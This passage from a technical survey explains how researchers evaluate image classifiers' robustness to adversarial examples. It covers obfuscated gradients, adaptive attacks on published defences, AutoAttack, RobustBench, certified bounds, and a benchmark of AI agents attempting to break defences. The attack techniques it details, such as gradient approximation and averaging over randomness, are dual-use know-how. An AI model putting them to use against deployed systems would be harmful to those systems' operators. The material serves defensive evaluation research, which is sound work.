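No attack can check every perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, so there are up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images within the budget. PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts tests 2,000 of them and relies on the gradient to find images that the classifier mislabels.

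A gradient-based attack works only if the gradient is informative and the attack's settings suit the model. Researchers tuned the standard attacks on earlier models, and a new defence may change the properties those attacks depend on. On a distilled network, for example, FGSM would have failed whether or not an adversarial example was nearby, so its failure was not evidence of robustness.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence is robust if the attack was likely to break a fragile one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new defence is fragile. If the attack breaks 95% of fragile defences of this kind, its failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If it breaks only 20% of them, its failure lowers the chance to 44%. Evaluators can make a failure more informative by studying the defence and adapting the attack to it.

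### Objections to the standard

One objection is that this standard has no end point. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, but no real evaluation can be that thorough. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on language models, accepts that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

A proof of robustness would be better, but *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that defences with proofs were still less robust than adversarially trained networks. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof usually covers only a specific set of images. At least one defence has held up under open-ended testing. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks by only about two percentage points.

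Another objection is the time required. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long re-implementing the defences they studied in 2018 as they spent evaluating them. Defenders can save evaluators much of this time by publishing their code and trained models.

The result of an adaptive attack depends on the evaluator's skill, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A weak evaluator, or a defender who would prefer not to find a flaw, reports a higher robust accuracy than a strong evaluator. In one comparison from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and a group of people succeeded 100%.

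Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the attack also breaks the undefended model and other defences already known to be weak. This can catch a faulty attack, but it can't show that the attack suits the new defence. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack depends less on the evaluator's skill, but it isn't adapted to the defence either. It is better to treat every result as an upper bound on the model's robustness and let other researchers try to lower it.

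### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied this standard to defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they examined nine accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design. Networks trained on single-step examples, by contrast, learn to mask their gradients during training. The researchers describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients:

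- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence alters the image or the network at random. A single gradient is then a poor guide to the average.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients can occur when a defence passes an image through a network many times, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the passes. If each pass halves the gradient, 100 passes shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

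To get around shattered gradients, the attacker runs the defence unchanged but computes the gradient through a smooth function that behaves similarly. For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. For vanishing or exploding gradients, the attacker can describe the image with different variables, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through the repeated computation.

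Suppose a defence rounds each input of the toy classifier to the nearest tenth. The output changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM leaves (0.6, 0.2) unchanged. But rounding barely changes the input, so the attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient. With ε = 0.16, the sign step gives (0.44, 0.36), which rounds to (0.4, 0.4), where f = −0.4. The defence raises the smallest L∞ change that works only from about 0.143 to about 0.15.

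The table compares the accuracy that defenders reported under attack with what Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured.

| Defence | Kind of gradient | Dataset | Reported | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
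| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The perturbation budget was 0.031 under L∞, except for attacks on the input transformations, which used L2. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones before classifying it.

Of the other three papers, one proposed randomly switching off units in the network, and had tested this only against a single-step gradient attack. Accuracy fell to 0% under attack. Another proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, which its creators said they had not intended as a defence. Its accuracy fell to 5%. The last proposed Defense-GAN, which the attack only partly broke, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST.

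Thermometer encoding was meant to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defenders' own results were a sign that something was wrong, because the version with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model.

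When re-measured, the network with the encoding had an accuracy of 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without it. The network had been trained against an attack that missed many of its errors, so training did not correct them.

The paper that introduced random resizing considered an attack that averages over more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Such an attack later made the classifier assign the attacker's chosen label to every image.

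The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Na and colleagues' network kept 15% at about half that budget, close to the 16% they had claimed. The sample was small, with nine papers from one conference, though reviewers had accepted all of them.

### Warning signs and checklists

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients:

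- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack does not.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

None of these could happen with a perfect white-box attack. With no limit on the perturbation, for example, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.

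In 2019, Carlini and colleagues expanded these signs into a longer checklist. They advised evaluators to attack the complete defence, including any image preprocessing, and to check that doubling the number of iterations does not make the attack more successful. They also recommended trying gradient-free attacks and at least 10,000 random perturbations per image.

The guidance warns against counting similar attacks as separate evidence. The basic iterative method and PGD differ mainly in their starting point, so a defence that stops one will probably stop the other. The guidance also recommends combining attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool a different half of the images, averaging over either attack alone gives 50% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 0%.

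Carlini and colleagues describe the checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to pass every item, and note that some of the strongest defences of the time, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, did not.

Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the five warning signs as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. The paper that introduced this defence reports that it shows none of the five signs.

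Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with adversarial training at either 2/255 or 4/255. At 4/255, accuracy under 10-step PGD was 50.94% without noise. With one form of the noise, accuracy rose to 60.60%, but it fell to 44.50% when the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws. The noise had made the network less robust, as it did in all 16 combinations of network, noise and budget that they tested.

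The comparison is fair even though the averaged attack uses 25 times as many gradients, because a network without noise returns the same gradient every time. The evidence that the defence passes the checks is weaker. Popovic and colleagues rely mostly on the original paper for this, and they repeat only the comparison between one-step and iterative attacks.

A noisy defence could pass because the noise weakens one-step and iterative attacks alike, so the iterative attack can still succeed more often. Carlini and colleagues had also warned that attacks without gradients do poorly on randomised models, so they may not reveal the problem either. Although a warning sign is strong evidence of a faulty evaluation, an evaluation can therefore be faulty without showing one. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks that average over randomness, but acknowledge that even these may miss some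 cases.

### Thirteen defences re-examined

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defence papers testing with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and found that all of them were weaker than reported. Three of the thirteen papers still had no real analysis of adaptive attacks.

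The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the defences, all under L∞. The budget was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Reported | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
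| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

The original evaluations had failed for several reasons. For the diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes, the main problem was that the defenders had run PGD for only ten steps of ε/10, too few to cross the ε-box. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Restarts and a different kind of attack removed the remaining 10%.

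The apparent robustness of the defence based on error-correcting codes came from a numerical instability. The defenders reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and argued that the fall in accuracy as ε grew was evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy that high was a sign that the attacks were failing, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.

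In other cases the attack optimised the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses a separate detector for each class and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The defenders' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defence to withstand their attacks, because its creators seemed to have done everything right.

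One detection method flagged inputs whose logits changed unusually when it added noise. It could recognise images from PGD, which the model tends to label with abnormally high confidence, and images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which lie abnormally close to the decision boundary. An attack designed with knowledge of the method, aiming for ordinary confidence and an ordinary response to noise, reduced the detection rate from a reported 71.4% to 0%.

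Three of the defences in the table made adversarial training less effective. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 32% accuracy, while the same architecture keeps more than 40% with adversarial training alone. k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and was meant to destroy gradients, lost almost all its accuracy. Asymmetrical adversarial training was also less robust than ordinary PGD training. Defenders who add a component to adversarial training should therefore compare the result with adversarial training alone.

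Tramèr and colleagues leave open the possibility that some of the underlying ideas have value. When they attacked ME-Net's classifier without its reconstruction step, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although the classifier had never been trained on adversarial examples. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the results do not give a failure rate for defences in general. But they made the selection before knowing the outcomes, and they report all of them. The creators of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

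None of the attacks needed a new technique, and all were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in how researchers evaluated defences, and argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by March 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says it scales poorly to large models, protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

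Some defenders now publish adaptive attacks on their own work. *ATAC* (2025) proposes a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tests it with two attacks that have full access to its components. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes and attacks another CLIP defence, which looks for signs that an image is adversarial. An attack that also tried to suppress those signs reduced the defence's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%. Without the defence, accuracy under the same attack was 0.3%.

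The 27.2% accuracy depends on how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. Multiplying that weight by ten weakened the attack, and accuracy rose to 34.7%. A weight between the two, or a different objective, might reduce accuracy below 27.2%.

Simple image transformations are still used as defences, years after attackers first broke them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on images of web-shop pages shown to AI agents. With JPEG compression, one of the transformations that failed in 2018, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The uncertainty is large (the range for the 8.3% figure is 1.7% to 16.7%), but for both defences the ranges for informed and uninformed attackers do not overlap.

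Privacy researchers have made the same mistake. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. Researchers had tested these defences with fixed attacks and settings, and simple adaptations of the attacks recovered considerably more private information against most of them.

### AI agents as evaluators

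If AI agents could adapt attacks by themselves, evaluation would cost less and depend less on human skill. AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents can do this. To build it, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code. They found 211 suitable papers but got the code to run for only 46, which yielded 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

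An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within a standard L∞ budget. The attack succeeds if accuracy on the altered images is less than half that on the originals. The table combines the March 2025 results with those in the July conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real implementations broken |
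|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The exercises contain the same kinds of defence as the real implementations, but their code is written to be easy to read. The gap therefore reflects the difficulty of working with research code as well as the difficulty of designing attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11 of those. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

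Some of the agent's failures were more like those of human evaluators. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could follow the gradient without getting closer to an adversarial example, and it never correctly fixed the problem.

A perfect attacker might not score 100% on the real implementations, because some defences may be too robust to count as broken. For example, Tashiro and colleagues' attack left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 44.00% accuracy, down from 87.3% on unaltered images. The scores could also be too high, since published attacks on some of the defences may have been in the models' training data. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly help.

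The March runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, any defender could run an agent against a defence before publishing it. A successful attack would be useful, but failure by an agent that breaks only 37% of defences would be weak evidence of robustness.

These scores are for 2025 models, and newer ones probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without access to those earlier methods, so they were mostly building on human work. Even so, the result weakens the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That claim still holds for a fixed procedure, but an agent can read a defence's code and change its attack in response.

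## Standard attack suites and their limits

Two teams can report different robust accuracies for the same network because results depend on the evaluator's skill and choice of settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidance could produce a poor evaluation. They proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that anyone can run. They meant it as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest possible attack.

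### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein identified three weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, its updates do not depend on how many steps remain, and it does not adapt when the loss stops rising. In their tests, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was tiny, so running more steps helped little.

Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ε-box, and halves it when progress stalls. The first check comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total, down to a minimum of 6%. In a 100-step attack, the checks therefore come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if either of these is true:

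- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It therefore explores the box with large steps early on, then searches around the best point with smaller ones. Each update also adds a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

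The bent toy classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 10 · max(0, x₂ − 0.28), shows why this helps. With a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.15, PGD kept jumping between x₂ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.35. Only half of those steps raise the loss, so Auto-PGD's rule would halve the step to 0.075 and return to the better point, (0.3, 0.2). Without momentum, the next step reaches (0.3, 0.275), where f = −0.2 and the attack succeeds.

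Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the networks where it did worse had masked gradients, and a fixed step of 2ε happened to work best on those.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as they did in defensive distillation. The margin loss avoids this, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt it too. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

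DLR(x, y) = −(Z_y − Z_other) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

Here Z_other is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The loss is positive only if the network mislabels the image. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. It is still −0.5 with logits of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000, where the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not apply to the toy classifier.

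The table gives average robust accuracy over the 43 networks. The first row uses the fixed PGD setting that most often did best.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss made more difference than changing the step-size rule. The margin and DLR losses performed similarly on average, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and at most 5 points better.

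SDM, the 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, builds its losses from probabilities instead of logits, so very large logits could make it fail where the DLR loss would still work.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
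3. The targeted version of FAB, the minimum-norm attack that extends DeepFool, also with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve its objective, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The next table shows the accuracy of four networks under each attack alone, and why Croce and Hein wanted attacks of different kinds. The network with large logits is the one on which FAB earlier succeeded and PGD failed.

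| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large logits | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

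Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one of the 49 deterministic models. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.04%, almost the same as the 44.00% that Tashiro and colleagues reached after tuning their attack.

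On many adversarially trained networks, one attack lowered accuracy almost as far as the full suite did. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with extra unlabelled images, Auto-PGD on the DLR loss left 59.54% accuracy, and adding the other three attacks lowered it only to 59.53%. On all nine MNIST models, however, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the strongest or joint strongest attack, which suggests that the gradient attacks may have overestimated robustness there.

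### RobustBench

AutoAttack made a public ranking practical because the organisers could test every entry the same way. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the L2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Earlier researchers had chosen these values so that the correct label should stay the same within the budget.

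Each entry needs a public paper and a trained model, which the organisers test themselves. They accept a model without its weights only temporarily, and mark the result as unverified. They exclude three kinds of defence:

- **Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero**, for example because they round the input. Gradient-free attacks are usually weaker, and other workarounds have to be designed for each defence.
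- **Randomised classifiers.** The same image can get a different label on each run, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. Averaging gradients over several runs may not be enough to attack them properly.
- **Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image.** Computing gradients through the whole process is difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences mostly make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They accept that excluding these defences may bias the ranking and say they will relax this rule if a reliable standard test appears.

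AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of deterministic classifiers with usable gradients. It lowered the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy under attack from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%, with Square Attack finding many errors that the gradient attacks had missed. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the accuracy further, to 7.40%.

Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points further than the gradient attacks do. The RobustBench leaderboard also has a column for the lowest accuracy recorded under any attack, and its organisers invite adaptive attacks on the entries.

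### The leading entries

The table compares early PGD-trained networks with the leaders under L∞, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| Dataset and budget | Early PGD-trained network | Leading network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.04% (87.14%) | 73.71% (93.68%) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 27.6% (63.4%) | 62.12% (78.80%) |

The early ImageNet figure comes from 1,000 images. Both leading networks date from 2024, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the benchmark still had no newer entries in July 2026.

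Which CIFAR-10 network ranks first depends on which attacks are included. Bunzel uses AutoAttack scores and puts a network with MeanSparse first, at 75.28%. MeanSparse is an add-on for trained networks that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. A copy of the RobustBench documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page gives the same network 73.10%, below the 73.71% of a network with the same architecture but without MeanSparse.

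The documentation seems to list the lowest accuracy that any attack has found, since its figures for three older networks match the leaderboard's column for that and not its AutoAttack column. If so, another attack found errors in the MeanSparse network that AutoAttack had missed, and MeanSparse's apparent advantage disappeared. AutoAttack may have missed them because the gradient is zero wherever MeanSparse replaces a value. A second architecture shows the same pattern, scoring 71.07% without MeanSparse and 68.94% with it. The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% is an AutoAttack score, so it may be too high as well.

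Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from more and better training data. With the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, accuracy rose from 59.53% for a 2019 entry to 67.31% for a 2023 entry trained with images from better generative models. A larger network from the same 2023 work reached 70.69%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) went further in the same direction in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and produced the 73.71% network. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) puts that network's training set at 300 million distinct images and its training computation at over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that larger models and datasets would bring diminishing gains, with robust accuracy levelling off near 90%. From a small test on images that had fooled their network,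 they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer matched their original labels. If they are right, a budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, and 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target at that budget.

Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 networks and 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. On average, the robust networks were 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

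A high score is also weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of image change. In a demonstration on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network was 74.4% accurate, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But adversarial training does improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption.

### Randomised defences and purification

AutoAttack has a separate version for the randomised classifiers that RobustBench excludes. In this version, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it improves the attack on average over 20 runs. Croce and Hein dropped FAB from this version because the images FAB produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label.

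They ran this version in nine tests of randomised defences. Accuracy was lower than reported in every test, and by more than 10 points in seven. For ME-Net with adversarial training, accuracy on 1,000 images fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack had reduced it only to 32%, although the two teams may have tested different networks. A fixed suite can sometimes match an attack designed by hand.

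Habibi and colleagues' 2026 defence is a harder case. Their network passes information between units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. They did not train it on adversarial examples, yet they report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the randomised version of AutoAttack, higher than that of any network in the deterministic ranking.

Habibi and colleagues also made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on the new network. Accuracy was 70.59%, six points lower than under the white-box suite. As in earlier cases of gradient masking, the white-box attacks must have missed many errors. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. They also cite the network's 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack as a sign that its gradients are informative, but the transfer result is evidence against that.

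The choice of settings may add to the problem. Habibi and colleagues report robust accuracy from 0.02% to 76.63% across ten configurations, and their main result comes from the configuration that scored best under the same attack. Choosing settings by a suite's score can favour robust networks, but also networks that the suite attacks badly. Testing with a different attack, held back until the settings are final, would help to distinguish the two.

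Purification defences try to clean an image before classifying it. DiffPure, for example, adds noise and then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise and any perturbation. Habibi and colleagues cite robust accuracies of 71.29% for DiffPure and 70.47% for a later method, both under the randomised AutoAttack. But Lee and Kim (2023), who proposed the later method in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found PGD with averaged gradients to be a considerably stronger test of such defences than AutoAttack, so these scores should not be compared with those of adversarially trained networks.

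### Cutting the suite down

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a defence that is hard to attack for another reason. The defence classifies an image by comparing its internal features with an average for each class, and it computes these averages partly from its own initial predictions for a whole batch of images. When a small perturbation changes one of those predictions, the averages change abruptly, and the gradient from the previous step may no longer point in a useful direction.

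Wang therefore attacked two stand-ins, the ordinary classifier inside the defence and a smoothed copy of the whole defence, and tested the resulting images on the defence itself. Wang also ran Square Attack directly on the defence. Adding the defence to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.7% to 91.9%. This evaluation suits the defence better than AutoAttack alone would, but it relies heavily on transfer from the stand-ins, so a stronger direct attack could still reduce the gain in robust accuracy.

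To save computation, Wang also left out FAB, judging it too weak to threaten the models in the study, and cut each attack from 100 steps to 40. Bartoldson and colleagues' code had done the same. For the CIFAR datasets, Wang used only a quarter of the test images.

Wang estimates that the reduced evaluation gives scores about 0.5 points too high. For the four CIFAR-10 networks without the defence, the scores were between 0 and 0.6 points above those in RobustBench's documentation. Using only 2,500 of the 10,000 test images adds a larger sampling uncertainty, about 1.5 points either way at an accuracy near 74%. This uncertainty affects comparisons with the leaderboard more than Wang's own comparisons, which use the same images with and without the defence.

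Leaving out FAB probably makes little difference on ordinary adversarially trained networks, where Auto-PGD finds almost every error that the full suite finds. It is riskier on unusual networks. On one network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, accuracy was 29.10% under FAB, 29.73% under the better Auto-PGD attack, and 26.93% under the full suite. An evaluator cannot know beforehand which kind of network a new defence will be.

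### Testing the attack instead of the model

When an attack fails, an evaluator can look for signs that the attack itself went wrong. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six automatic checks, each with a suggested fix. Two test the model for missing gradients and for predictions that change from run to run. Two test the attack's path for a loss that was still improving when the attack stopped and for a successful image that the attack found but did not return. The last two automate checks for older warning signs, namely transferred examples that work better than the attack's own and an attack that fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

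The bent toy classifier shows how an attack can lose a successful image. Auto-PGD's rule led to (0.3, 0.275), where the label was wrong. One more step of 0.075 would raise x₂ to 0.35, where f is 0.2 and the label is correct again. An attack that returns only its final image would then report a failure. Keeping the best image found along the way fixes this without extra computation.

Another approach is to test the attack on a problem with a known answer. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) modify the defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. They replace the network's final layer with a two-class layer, trained to give one label to images very close to the original and the other label to at least one image at the edge of the budget. A sound attack should find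 an image with the second label.

For 11 of 13 published defences, the original attack failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken the defences passed it. The test can therefore expose a weak attack even if nobody has yet found a better one. Passing is weaker evidence about an attack's strength than failing, because errors in the original network may be harder to find than the one the researchers planted.

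### Certified bounds

A certificate is a mathematical proof that gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. RobustBench does not measure lower bounds because they are often far too low, especially for networks that were not trained to be certified. For networks that were, the two bounds can be close. One such MNIST network has a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so no future attack can lower that score by more than 0.64 percentage points. The accuracy originally reported under attack was 96.38%. No leading CIFAR-10 score has a comparably close lower bound.
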